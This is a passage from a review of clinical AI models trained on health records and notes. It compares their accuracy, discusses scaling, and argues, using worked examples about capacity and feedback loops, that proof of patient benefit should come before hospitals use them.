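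Zhang and colleagues trained models of different sizes on MIMIC-IV, which gave them about 267 million training tokens. Larger models made better predictions up to 28 million parameters, after which the improvement levelled off because there was too little data. MIMIC-IV, a public dataset that many researchers rely on, is therefore too small to train a large event model well.

*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* applied the same method to Cosmos. The data covered 118 million patients and 151 billion tokens, of which 136 billion were for training, about 500 times as many as Zhang and colleagues had. The best model size and the best number of tokens grew at nearly the same rate:

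best number of parameters ∝ computing^0.520

best number of tokens ∝ computing^0.512

Developers with ten times the computing power should therefore make the model about 3.3 times as large and train it on about 3.3 times as many tokens. The researchers trained three Comet models, with 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion parameters. The largest was the most accurate on nearly every task, and accuracy on most tasks showed no sign of levelling off.

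This is strong evidence that event models need far more data than one hospital has. It is weaker evidence that the data should come from many hospitals, because the researchers did not compare pooled data with data from the same number of patients in one very large health system.

Comet was tested on 78 tasks against supervised models trained separately for each task on up to 5 million labelled histories. The table shows, for several groups of tasks, the number on which the largest Comet model had the higher AUROC.

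| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Comet ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in type 2 diabetes | 14 | 10 |
| Outcomes in high blood pressure | 10 | 4, with 2 ties |
| Outcomes in hyperlipidaemia (high blood fats) | 8 | 0 |
| Flare-ups of chronic disease | 5 | 4 |
| New diseases within two years | 6 | 1 |
| Telling similar diseases apart | 18 | 18 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 1 | 1 |

Comet did well for a model with no training on any of these tasks. For readmission it scored 0.770, against 0.718 for the best supervised model. Its results on new diseases look better when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, where it was ahead on all six. This measure gives more weight to false alarms when an outcome is rare.

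Comet was clearly weaker than the supervised model at predicting strokes and heart attacks in patients with hyperlipidaemia whose treatment had just changed. It scored 0.815 against 0.855 for stroke within a year, and 0.809 against 0.855 for heart attack. The researchers say the reason is unclear. High blood fats are probably not the cause, because Comet also did worse on stroke in patients with high blood pressure and on first heart attacks in the general population. Too few simulations could explain some of this for rare events, but Comet also did worse on strokes within three years, which 11% of the hyperlipidaemia patients had. A hospital that mainly wants to predict heart attacks and strokes would do better with a conventional model.

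Comet's lead over the supervised models in every test of telling similar diseases apart also calls for some caution, because the researchers had trained the supervised models on a much wider range of patients, not to separate these particular diseases. In one test, the models had to distinguish pancreatic cancer from gallbladder inflammation and seven other conditions, using records from before the diagnosis. Comet scored 0.818 and the supervised model scored 0.481, slightly worse than chance.

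Comet's predictions may also have relied on doctors' own suspicions. A patient who has had a pancreas scan and a referral to a cancer surgeon probably has a doctor who already suspects cancer. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether Comet detected the disease early or detected signs that someone was looking for it, and only early detection would help the doctor.

### Curiosity-0826-4B

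Nagarathnam and colleagues describe Comet's successor, which Epic completed in 2026. It has 4.3 billion parameters and can process 16,384 tokens at once, twice as many as Comet. Its training data include records from 49 million children, who were excluded from Comet's training data.

The most surprising change was in the best ratio of training tokens to parameters, which fell from about 1,000 in the Comet study to about 75 for the new model. The Comet study had noted that its ratio agreed with earlier work on MIMIC. For the new model, the researchers changed the tokens, tuned the training settings more carefully and shuffled the data better, so the older ratio was probably due in large part to inefficient training rather than a fixed property of medical records.

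The difference decides whether such a model is practical at all. Curiosity's training data hold 289 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, a model of this size would need 4.3 trillion, or about 15 passes through the data. At 75 it needs about 320 billion, or roughly one pass. (The ratio applies only to the first stage of training. A second stage, to teach the model to use longer histories, brought the total to 755.6 billion tokens, or about 176 per parameter.)

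For predicting adult readmissions, the AUROC rose from 0.772 with the largest earlier model to 0.799. NYUTron also scored 0.799 on its own hospital's notes, but with different patients and after fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. The average error in predicted length of stay fell only slightly, from 2.85 to 2.77 days, and predictions of new asthma became a little worse.

Laboratory predictions improved most, with the average error for HbA1c and three cholesterol measures falling by 18 to 46%. Comet had done worse than supervised models on all four, and reductions this large would be enough to overtake them. The finer buckets are a plausible cause, but the researchers changed the model's size and training at the same time and can't separate the effects.

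The new death token allowed them to test predictions of mortality.

| When the model makes the prediction | Death within | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Start of hospice care | 3 to 30 days | 0.821 to 0.848 |
| Start of a hospital stay | 7 to 30 days | 0.916 to 0.942 |
| End of an outpatient visit | 365 days | 0.921 |

The hospice scores are lower because almost everyone in a hospice is close to death, so the model has to distinguish patients who will die this week from those who will die next month. In an outpatient clinic, much of the score comes from separating frail patients from healthy ones, which is easier and less useful to a doctor who can see which patients are frail.

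These results also depend on which deaths hospitals record. Hospitals reliably record deaths on their own wards but may never learn that a patient died at home. That patient then counts as a survivor in both the training and test data, so a model that correctly predicts the death can be marked wrong.

Nagarathnam and colleagues tested the model only retrospectively, and they write that good results of this kind do not establish that the estimates are "calibrated individual clinical risks". They call for prospective tests, calibration checks at each hospital and in different groups of patients, and evidence that the predictions improve care. They also warn against using the model to choose treatments. Doctors give stronger drugs to sicker patients, so a simulated future may link a drug with a bad outcome it did not cause.

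Such checks are more necessary because Epic's researchers set aside a random tenth of patients for testing, who were new to the model but came from the same hospitals and years as the patients it was trained on. Delphi-2M, which has about 2,000 times fewer parameters, has passed a harder test of transfer in Denmark. Researchers at health systems that contribute to Cosmos have had access to Epic's earlier models since February 2026 and could run their own local tests, but a hospital outside Cosmos can't yet find out how well the approach would work on its patients.

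## The case for proof of patient benefit before use

Curiosity's developers want evidence that its predictions improve care before hospitals rely on them. Some researchers would set the same condition for every model described so far, whether it learned from notes, codes or the web. They accept that many of these models are accurate, but argue that an accurate model won't necessarily leave a hospital's patients better off.

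### The Stanford review

Wornow and colleagues at Stanford argued for proof of patient benefit before use in their review of 84 models. Most of the models were trained on small collections such as MIMIC-III or on biomedical papers. The models of patient histories were hard to compare because few papers used the same tasks, and even tasks with the same name, such as predicting a long hospital stay, could have different definitions.

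Developers claim six advantages for these models over conventional prediction software. *The shaky foundations of large language models and foundation models* (2023), the journal version of the review, examines which of these advantages each model's original paper tested and proposes better tests.

| Claimed advantage | Evidence by 2023 | What the reviewers wanted researchers to measure |
|---|---|---|
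| More accurate predictions | Ample | Accuracy among the patients staff have time to help; calibration in different groups |
| Less need for labelled data | Fairly good for history models, little for language models | Accuracy with a stated number of labelled examples |
| Cheaper to put into use | Little | Staff time and computing costs saved |
| New applications, such as explaining scan reports to patients | Little | What staff do with the output, and whether they keep using it |
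| Combining codes, notes and other data | Little | Performance on tasks that need more than one kind of data |
| Easier interaction through written questions | Little | Users' satisfaction, time and effort |

Most existing tests were popular because a computer could score them. The reviewers point out that a model's high precision at picking out terms in 2,000 MIMIC-III discharge notes is a poor reason to use it across a health system to identify patients at risk of suicide.

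Later researchers have met some of these requests. NYUTron's developers reported how accurate the model was with different numbers of labelled examples. Stanford's EHRSHOT records now come with 15 standard tasks. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* used these tasks to compare general-purpose models with a version of the event model CLMBR. The two approaches did about equally well, and the researchers repeated the comparison on UK Biobank. *A multimodal generative model for structured and unstructured electronic health records* describes a model that combines codes and notes.

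Researchers have made much less progress on showing that patients benefit. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores* cites a recent systematic review of language models applied to records in children's and surgical care, which found almost no evaluation in real clinical work. *Position* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 5% of published external evaluations of medical AI use real patient data. In April 2026, Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg argued in *Nature Medicine* that few researchers had evaluated healthcare AI for clinical benefit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*. They suggested that research funding may reward novelty and high scores instead. This lack of evaluation does not show that the models fail to help patients.

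The argument for waiting has three premises: a test score measures agreement with past records, the benefit of a prediction depends on what staff do with it, and acting on predictions changes the outcomes. If all three are true, a test score alone can't show that a model is helpful or safe.

### Test scores and past records

A hospital's records describe what clinicians noticed and decided as well as how ill the patient was. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) reports on models given only administrative data and data on the care team's activity, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. Across about 42.9 million hospital stays, these models performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record. Models may therefore often score well by detecting what doctors already suspect, as Comet may have done with pancreatic cancer.

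Records also don't show whether untested patients have a disease. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that detects structural heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a cheap and common test. Researchers can check the model's results only for patients who also had an echocardiogram, which costs about 20 times as much. Suppose 30% of those patients have the disease, and the model catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags 20% of healthy people. Then 63% of its flags are correct. If only 5% of everyone with an ECG has the disease, that figure falls to 17%, yet the model is most useful in this wider group, where it could find cases that doctors would otherwise miss.

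This premise is weaker for some outcomes than for others. A model that predicts deaths in hospital, for example, is predicting a fact rather than a clinician's opinion. Researchers can also run a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions on new patients but staff don't see them. Such a trial doesn't depend on old records, but it can't show what would happen if staff saw the predictions and acted on them.

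### A ward that can follow up 50 patients

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) points out that a risk model affects patients only through the decisions people make. Staff have limited time, but Wornow and colleagues note that the usual accuracy measures assume "an infinite capacity to act".

Suppose a hospital discharges 1,000 patients in a week, and 120 of them will return within 30 days. Its nurses have time to phone the 50 patients with the highest scores. The table compares three invented models.

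| Model | Returning patients among the 50 called | Pairs ranked correctly among the other 950 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 70% | 0.73 |
| B | 20 | 85% | 0.85 |
| C | 30 | 60% | 0.69 |

If models A and B pick the same 50 patients, B's much higher AUROC makes no difference to anyone, because it only reflects better ranking of patients who get no call. Model C has the lowest AUROC but is the most useful. If calls prevent one in ten of the readmissions that would otherwise occur among the patients called, using A or B prevents two a week and using C prevents three. The reviewers therefore recommend measuring precision among the top-ranked patients, which is 40% for A and B and 60% for C.

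Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, build such limits into a measure called net benefit, which weighs the good done by acting on correct flags against the harm of acting on false ones. If the hospital would accept nine wasted calls to reach one returning patient, the calculation per 1,000 patients is:

net benefit = returning patients called − other patients called ÷ 9

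Calling all 480 patients flagged in the report's first worked example would give 96 − 384 ÷ 9, or about 53. Making only 50 calls, with model A, gives 20 − 30 ÷ 9, or about 17. Most of the difference comes from the shortage of nurses.

Hospitals can sometimes relax such a limit. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, an intensive care unit has three free beds, and converting surgical beds for very high-risk patients recovers part of the lost benefit, although each false alarm then wastes more resources. Without extra capacity, a prediction may only add to the workload. A family doctor interviewed for *Risk prediction tools in multiple long-term conditions management* said that for struggling practices such information "just is another burden".

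A hospital's capacity to respond to a prediction matters less when the response is easy to provide. Stanford HAI gives the example of a heart disease risk score that leads doctors to prescribe statins, which are widely available and benefit most people who take them. Capacity matters more for phone calls from nurses, and the patients at highest risk may not be the ones a call can help. Someone with advanced heart failure may return to the hospital whatever the nurse says, while a patient at moderate risk may only need help with a prescription.

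### When a prediction changes the outcome

A model's accuracy can change once staff act on its predictions. A forecast of low blood pressure can lead a doctor to prevent it, whereas a forecast of rain has no effect on the weather. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) use a similar comparison to explain this problem in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*.

Sometimes a model's predictions appear accurate because acting on them harmed patients. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre trains a model to predict six-month survival and treats only patients with good predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer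 get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre withholds it from the patients it helps most.

Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and the centre used to give them all radiotherapy. Among those with slow-growing tumours, 60 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Among those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without it.

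The opposite can happen when a prediction leads to more care. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis, so that staff can give fluids and hydrocortisone early. Suppose that without early treatment, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would develop dangerously low blood pressure, and that early treatment halves the number in the high-risk group to 20.

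| | Radiotherapy withheld | Low blood pressure treated early |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes per 100 high-risk patients, before the model | 60 deaths | 40 episodes |
| Bad outcomes per 100 high-risk patients, with the model | 80 deaths | 20 episodes |
| AUROC before | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| AUROC with the model in use | 0.71 | 0.60 |

A hospital that monitored only AUROC would keep the model that led to 20 earlier deaths and might withdraw the one that prevented 20 emergencies.

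Checking calibration would at least reveal a problem with the cancer model, which would predict 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 20% survived. The usual response is to retrain the model on recent data, but this would lower the prediction to 20% and make withholding treatment look justified. Balcarcel and colleagues describe the same cycle with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. In their example, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient, just below the hospital's 10% cut-off for ECMO. The hospital stops offering ECMO to such patients, they die, and the retrained model predicts that none will survive.

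The successful sepsis model would also lose its calibration, because fewer patients would become ill than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is calibrated both before and after staff start using it can't have been useful, because staff either didn't change treatment or changed it only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

In their deliberately simple setting, the model considers one yes-or-no fact about each patient, and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Real doctors already vary treatment from patient to patient, so a hospital can't simply infer harm or benefit from a change in AUROC. In simulations of this setting, harmful self-fulfilling predictions appeared even without extreme treatment effects, sometimes with a rise in AUROC of more than 0.1. Both papers use hypothetical patients, so they show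 that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

The danger is greatest when a prediction of a poor outcome leads to less care. A readmission model that prompts extra phone calls may waste nurses' time, but it is unlikely to cause the readmissions it predicts. A mortality model that prompts conversations about palliative care is harder to judge, because some patients may then decline aggressive treatment and die sooner. That may be what they want or it may be a harm, and the model's accuracy score doesn't show which.

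The case for requiring proof of patient benefit therefore holds, although accuracy still matters. A model that ranks patients no better than chance can't direct help to the right ones, so a poor score is a good reason to reject it. To show benefit, researchers need to compare patients whose clinicians have the model with similar patients whose clinicians don't. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend choosing at random which clinicians get access. Even then, a trial shows only the effects it was designed to test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example that a trial showing AI-written summaries save time would not show that they preserve the clinical meaning.

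### Should every use wait for a trial?

Requiring proof of patient benefit seems excessive for some operational uses. *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* suggests that tools for diagnosis and treatment may need randomised trials, while non-clinical tools that make staff more productive may not always need them. Simulation can sometimes provide enough evidence. For *Many happy returns* (2024), researchers simulated a hospital blood bank before building a model, to find out whether even perfect predictions would reduce platelet waste enough to make the model worth building.

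This is a good reply for predictions of bed demand or insurance denials, but only while staff use them for administration. If a ward starts discharging patients early because the model expected them to leave on Tuesday, it is using a planning tool to make clinical decisions. Time savings may not help staff or patients. A *JAMA* report warned that hospitals may ask clinicians to see more patients in the time saved, according to Medical Economics.

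Supporters of early use can also argue that it would be inconsistent to demand a trial of a language model but not of the risk scores already in treatment guidelines. Reiter (2026) notes in *AI in Healthcare* that medicine expects several good randomised trials before it accepts that a treatment works. But van Amsterdam and colleagues acknowledge that risk scores generally enter guidelines because they predict well. One example is the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

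The inconsistency is real, but it is at least as good a reason to test the old scores as to exempt new models from testing. The argument for exemption is stronger when a hospital already acts on a score and the new model only replaces it. If nurses already phone the 50 patients with the highest LACE scores, choosing those 50 more accurately is a small change. Replacing a score that doctors use to withhold treatment is riskier, because a more accurate model can still lead them to withhold it from patients who would benefit.

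The most serious objection to requiring proof is that patients may suffer while researchers collect it. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes a model that used wearable sensors to predict deterioration 8 to 24 hours before standard hospital alerts. If staff can use that time to save lives, delaying the model's use by several years would lead to avoidable deaths. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a model may be out of date by the time a trial ends.

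But a hospital that adopts an ineffective tool also harms patients, by spending money and staff time that could have gone to something better. The National Academy of Medicine's *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* (2026) warns that such hospitals may also come to depend on vendors whose claims they can't check.

Trials don't always have to be slow. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* proposes reusing results from an earlier trial when a new model would have led to the same decisions for the same patients. The models compared in the paper often agreed on who was at high risk, so a trial of a new model would need to recruit fewer new patients. A hospital that can't introduce a model on every ward at once could also choose at random which wards start first and compare them with the wards still waiting. Patients on the waiting wards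 would wait little longer than they would have anyway.

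## Are record-trained models more accurate than general-purpose ones?

Trials take time and money, so hospitals usually choose which models to try by comparing their accuracy on past records. When developers have thousands of labelled examples for fine-tuning, models trained on clinical notes predict hospital outcomes most accurately. Without labelled examples, general-purpose models do better. They have also beaten medical models at finding information in coded records and doing calculations with it. But most of those medical models were trained on journal articles and exam questions, so these results are weak evidence about training on patients' records.

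### Twelve models in 2023

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* compared 12 models on three tasks built from MIMIC's notes. In MedNLI, the model decides whether a sentence from a note implies a statement written by a doctor, contradicts it or does neither. In RadQA, it answers doctors' questions by picking out the relevant words in a radiology report. In CLIP, it looks for sentences in a discharge summary that call for follow-up, such as an appointment or a repeat blood test, and labels each with the type of follow-up.

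The table shows accuracy on MedNLI, the share of RadQA answers that matched the correct one exactly, and an F1 score for CLIP. F1 combines precision and recall, and this version gives rare kinds of follow-up as much weight as common ones. Lehman and colleagues fine-tuned the first ten models and gave the last two only a prompt with solved examples.

| Model | Main training text | Parameters | MedNLI | RadQA | CLIP |
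|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | General | 220 million | 81.8% | 47.9% | 0.594 |
| Clinical-T5-Base-Ckpt | General, then notes | 220 million | 85.2% | 50.7% | 0.605 |
| Clinical-T5-Base | Notes | 220 million | 85.5% | 53.1% | 0.652 |
| RoBERTa-Large | General | 345 million | 85.2% | 52.1% | 0.677 |
| BioClinRoBERTa | Papers and notes | 345 million | 90.0% | 60.4% | 0.707 |
| GatorTron | Mostly notes | 345 million | 88.3% | 58.3% | 0.690 |
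| T5-Large | General | 770 million | 84.9% | 53.7% | 0.629 |
| Clinical-T5-Large | Notes | 770 million | 87.2% | 55.0% | 0.663 |
| PubMedGPT | Papers | 2.7 billion | 87.0% | 51.2% | 0.666 |
| T5-XL | General | 3 billion | 86.9% | 56.8% | 0.640 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | General | 11 billion | 80.8% | 30.0% | 0.178 |
| GPT-3 | General | 175 billion | 80.5% | 36.2% | 0.146 |

The three encoders with 345 million parameters give the clearest comparison, because they share a design. GatorTron and BioClinRoBERTa beat RoBERTa on every task in the table, although RoBERTa's training used more computing, so the clinical models' advantage did not come from size or computing. But BioClinRoBERTa processed about 30 times as many tokens of biomedical papers as of notes, and the papers may have helped. All the clinical models also had the advantage of training on notes from MIMIC, the source of all three tests.

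Clinical-T5-Large performed about as well as T5-XL, which is almost four times as large. The clinical model scored slightly higher on MedNLI and CLIP, while T5-XL gave more exactly correct answers on RadQA. On a RadQA measure that gives credit for partly correct answers, the clinical model led by 0.745 to 0.729.

This near-tie is the basis for the estimate, mentioned earlier, that the clinical model repays the computing used to train it after processing about 40 billion tokens. Leaving out fine-tuning, the formula is:

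tokens to break even = 3 × C × T ÷ (G − C)

C and G are the parameter counts of the clinical and general models, and T is the number of tokens the clinical model was trained on. With these values in billions, the result is 3 × 0.77 × 38 ÷ (3 − 0.77), or about 39 billion. Lehman and colleagues also give a version that accounts for the clinical vocabulary's lower token counts, which reduces the result to about 34 billion.

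The same reasoning makes a much weaker case for GatorTron. It beat T5-XL on all three tasks, but training it took nearly 20 times as much computing as training Clinical-T5-Large. If the University of Florida ran GatorTron instead of T5-XL once over each year's notes, it would take about 44 years to save as much computing as the training used. A hospital would have to want such a model for its accuracy. If a general model of the same size were available, GatorTron would save no computing.

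GPT-3 did poorly without fine-tuning. It scored lower even than T5-Base, a general-purpose model with about one 800th as many parameters, so its results are weak evidence against general-purpose models. On RadQA, GPT-3 did better than the small clinical models when they were fine-tuned on only 49 questions. On CLIP, it did worse than even models fine-tuned on only five discharge summaries. CLIP's annotators had followed conventions that are hard to guess from a prompt, such as marking the heading "Discharge Instructions:" as follow-up information if the next sentence was marked that way.

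These results justified fine-tuning a small clinical model in 2023. They are weak evidence about whether to do so today, because general-purpose models have improved greatly since GPT-3.

### Medical models against the models they came from

Developers often make a medical model by training a general one further, so comparing the two can test whether the extra training helped. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared seven medical language models with the general models they came from. They suspected that earlier comparisons had been unfair, because small changes to a prompt can change a model's score and developers tend to use a prompt that suits their own model. So for each model they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt format and solved examples, and kept the one that worked best on a separate set of questions.

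With these prompts, the medical models did significantly better on exam-style questions than the general-purpose models they were built from in 12.1% of comparisons, and significantly worse in 38.2%. In the rest, the difference was not significant.

Exam questions are a poor test of a hospital model, so the team added tasks based on real clinical notes and three more medical models. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, report the results on notes:

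| Solved examples in the prompt | Comparisons | Medical model better | Tie | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Three | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

After fine-tuning, the medical models led general-purpose ones by an average of 1.6% on medical knowledge questions but still had no significant overall advantage on questions about notes.

Two medical models, Clinical-Camel-70B and Med42-v1-70B, were built from a version of Llama 2 that Meta had not trained to follow instructions. Without examples in the prompt, Clinical-Camel beat that version on seven of eight note tasks and Med42 beat it on six, and neither did worse on any. Their extra training included conversations, so they may have learned how to answer a question rather than how to interpret a note. Clinical-Camel's results with three examples fit this explanation, since it beat the original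 on none of the three tasks and did worse on two.

The study is convincing on what it tested, which was mostly training on published medical text. Developers had adapted the models with journal articles, clinical guidelines, exam questions and general conversations, though the training data for two of the ten was not disclosed. None was known to have been trained on a large collection of patients' notes.

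Jiang and colleagues provide evidence that clinical notes are better training data than published medical text for predicting readmission. They fine-tuned their 1-billion-parameter model, Lang1, and a biomedical version of Llama of the same size on between 100 and 362,259 labelled notes. Lang1 scored higher at every number of labels, and its lead was largest with 100, at 17.9 percentage points of AUROC.

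### Lang1 and the ReMedE test

The strongest case for note-trained models comes from ReMedE, the Realistic Medical Evaluation, which Jiang and colleagues built from 668,331 NYU notes. It covers the same five kinds of prediction as the NYUTron tests. The test notes date from 2024, after all of Lang1's training data. The table shows the average, lowest and highest AUROC across the five tasks.

| Model | Parameters | Training on the tasks | Average AUROC | Range |
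|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1-1B | 1 billion | Full fine-tuning | 0.852 | 0.767–0.959 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 70 billion | Light fine-tuning | 0.805 | 0.704–0.915 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | None | 0.725 | 0.604–0.942 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | Full fine-tuning | 0.724 | 0.644–0.788 |
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | None | 0.595 | 0.494–0.698 |

Lang1 scored highest on all five tasks. The most informative comparison is with Llama 3.2 1B, which is about the same size and had the same kind of fine-tuning. Llama was pretrained on 9 trillion tokens of general text, nearly 30 times as many as Lang1 processed, but scored 0.128 lower. This is strong evidence that pretraining on notes helps a small model.

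The 70-billion-parameter model came much closer, with lighter fine-tuning. The researchers didn't have enough memory for full fine-tuning, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. More thorough training might have closed some of the 0.047 gap, but later results on MIMIC show that LoRA is not always a serious handicap.

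Even if the larger model became as accurate, Lang1 would need far less compute to run. By Lehman's formula, the savings would offset the compute used to train Lang1 after 3 × 1 × 314.5 ÷ (70 − 1), or about 14 billion tokens, which is slightly less than a year of notes at the University of Florida.

The limit of 512 tokens per note probably also favoured Lang1, because a 70-billion-parameter model can use much longer inputs and the limit removed more than half of a typical note. The ranking stayed the same when Jiang and colleagues gave models the full text without fine-tuning, but this doesn't show how fine-tuned models would have performed with it.

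DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o were given no labelled examples, while Lang1 had been fine-tuned on up to hundreds of thousands. This comparison is realistic for a hospital choosing between training its own model and buying access to a general-purpose one. But it doesn't show that Lang1 is better at interpreting notes. Without fine-tuning, Lang1 scored close to chance on these tasks, so DeepSeek R1 would be more accurate if neither model had labelled examples.

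GPT-4o's score is probably too low as well. The researchers could not obtain its internal probabilities, so they asked each question ten times and counted the answers, which allows only 11 possible risk scores. A patient with a 3% risk of death would get "no" all ten times in about 74% of cases, and would tie with patients who had almost no risk. On mortality, GPT-4o scored at most 0.698, the top of its range, while DeepSeek R1 reached 0.942. The scoring method may account for some of that difference.

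Lang1's developers also designed the test, which uses notes from the hospital where Lang1 was trained. It suits NYU, which wants a model for its own patients, but outsiders can't repeat it because the notes are confidential. It also doesn't include a frontier model from 2026, and general-purpose models have improved a lot since GPT-4o. The results are good evidence that fine-tuned Lang1 beat the general-purpose models available to its developers, but only indirect evidence of how it compares with the best current ones.

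### Tests that general-purpose models win

General-purpose models did much better than medical ones on *EHRStruct*, a test of coded records. Yang, Zhao and Shen (2025) gave 11 general and nine medical models 2,200 questions about real intensive-care patients and artificial ones. The models had to find entries, do arithmetic or make predictions. No medical model ranked in the top three on any of the 11 tasks with the artificial patients, and the pattern was similar with the real ones.

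Much of this gap reflects differences in the models' size and age. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three tasks with the artificial patients.

| Model | Kind | Finding entries | Averaging values | Arithmetic on trends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | General | 98 | 82 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | General | 79 | 56 | 70 |
| Qwen-72B | General | 15 | 48 | 41 |
| Med42-70B | Medical | 13 | 17 | 27 |
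| Qwen-7B | General | 1 | 24 | No valid answers |
| Meditron-7B | Medical | No valid answers | 6 | No valid answers |

Qwen-72B did better than Med42-70B, a medical model of about the same size, but both were far behind Gemini 2.5. A recent general-purpose model is therefore the better starting point for a hospital that wants to search and add up coded entries. The test does not show that learning from records would make a model worse at this task, because, according to Jeong and colleagues, Med42 and Meditron learned from exam questions, guidelines and papers.

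General-purpose models did poorly on some EHRStruct tasks. Their best AUROC was 0.587 for predicting death and 0.562 for predicting disease, both too low to be useful. The medical models gave no valid answers to these questions.

Newer benchmarks give mixed results, and they too mostly leave out patients' notes. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model that beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on a difficult set of health conversations. On published clinical cases, the model trailed the leading commercial models by 10 to 11 points and scored about the same as the general model it was built from. This fits what Jeong's team found with older models.

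*CLINICALMC* (Hou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed simulated patients from admission to discharge and found neither medical nor general models clearly better. On the English cases, which came from published case reports, the general model Mixtral-8x22B averaged 49.8%, the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 47.8% and GPT-5-mini 46.9%. Humans averaged 87.5%.

Medical systems also scored highest in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten systems on Chinese-language questions, including 365 based on real laboratory reports. The two medical systems, Baichuan-M4 and OpenEvidence, came first and second overall, although OpenEvidence scored only slightly higher than the general model Kimi-K3 (0.449 against 0.446). The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from two systems, especially because they had to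 use OpenEvidence through its website, under different conditions from the others.

*Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, cited earlier in support of general models, used exam questions and research abstracts and no patient records, so its results can't show which model would handle an emergency department's notes better.

How a model is trained may matter more for searching records than the subject of its training text. *Generalist Embedding Models Are Better at Short-Context Clinical Semantic Search* (Excoffier, Roehr and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models matched 1,000 reworded diagnoses to the originals, such as "heart deterioration" to "heart failure". The best general model matched 84.0% and the best clinical model 64.4%. GatorTronS, the encoder trained on synthetic clinical text, matched 41.1%.

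But unlike the clinical models, the general models that beat them had been trained to compare sentences. General models without that training scored between 31.5% and 52.1%, no better than most of the clinical models. PubMedBERT, a biomedical model, rose from 48.9% to 78.1% after other developers trained it to compare sentences. A model trained on clinical notes might improve as much with the same training.

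### Newer tests on hospital predictions

In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) provide some of the missing evidence on newer general-purpose models. They gave models the earlier notes from a MIMIC-III hospital stay and asked what would happen later in the stay, such as whether the patient would need dialysis or a ventilator. Another language model wrote the questions from the earlier notes and worked out the answers from the later ones.

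GPT-5 reached an AUROC of 0.795 with no training on the task. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 0.699, which rose to 0.799 after LoRA training on 6,400 questions. The training also cut its calibration error from 0.127 to 0.040, about the same as GPT-5's 0.042. The 0.004 difference in AUROC between the trained model and GPT-5 is well within sampling error, because the test had only 500 questions and each score has a standard error of at least 0.025.

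This is the best sign so far that a strong general-purpose model can predict hospital events from notes without labels. These events may be easier to predict than readmission, since a clinician can write that a patient's breathing is getting worse hours before anyone orders a ventilator. The study didn't test a note-trained model, so it doesn't show whether Lang1 or a similar model would have beaten GPT-5.

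The best results on coded records came from a general-purpose model that was further trained on records. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* fine-tuned the record-trained version of Mistral-7B described earlier, and it had the highest AUROC on all four of the study's MIMIC-IV tasks. The table shows the AUROCs for three of them.

| Model | Death in intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission within 30 days |
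|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B without further training | 0.559 | 0.627 | 0.528 |
| XGBoost, a conventional method | 0.817 | 0.868 | 0.742 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 0.824 | 0.860 | 0.766 |
| CLMBR-T, an event model, fine-tuned | 0.861 | 0.915 | 0.762 |
| Mistral-7B trained on records, then fine-tuned | 0.887 | 0.932 | 0.775 |

When Mistral-7B was fine-tuned without the extra training on records, its AUROC was lower on all four tasks, so the records improved performance beyond what the labels alone achieved. Both the training on records and the fine-tuning used LoRA, which suggests that LoRA can work well on a model already trained on English text.

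Two of the competing models were at a disadvantage, because BioClinical ModernBERT could accept only about half as much text as Mistral, and CLMBR-T had no equivalent for about a fifth of the events in the data. XGBoost is also worth considering for hospitals, since it came within 0.033 of the best model on readmission and costs very little to run.

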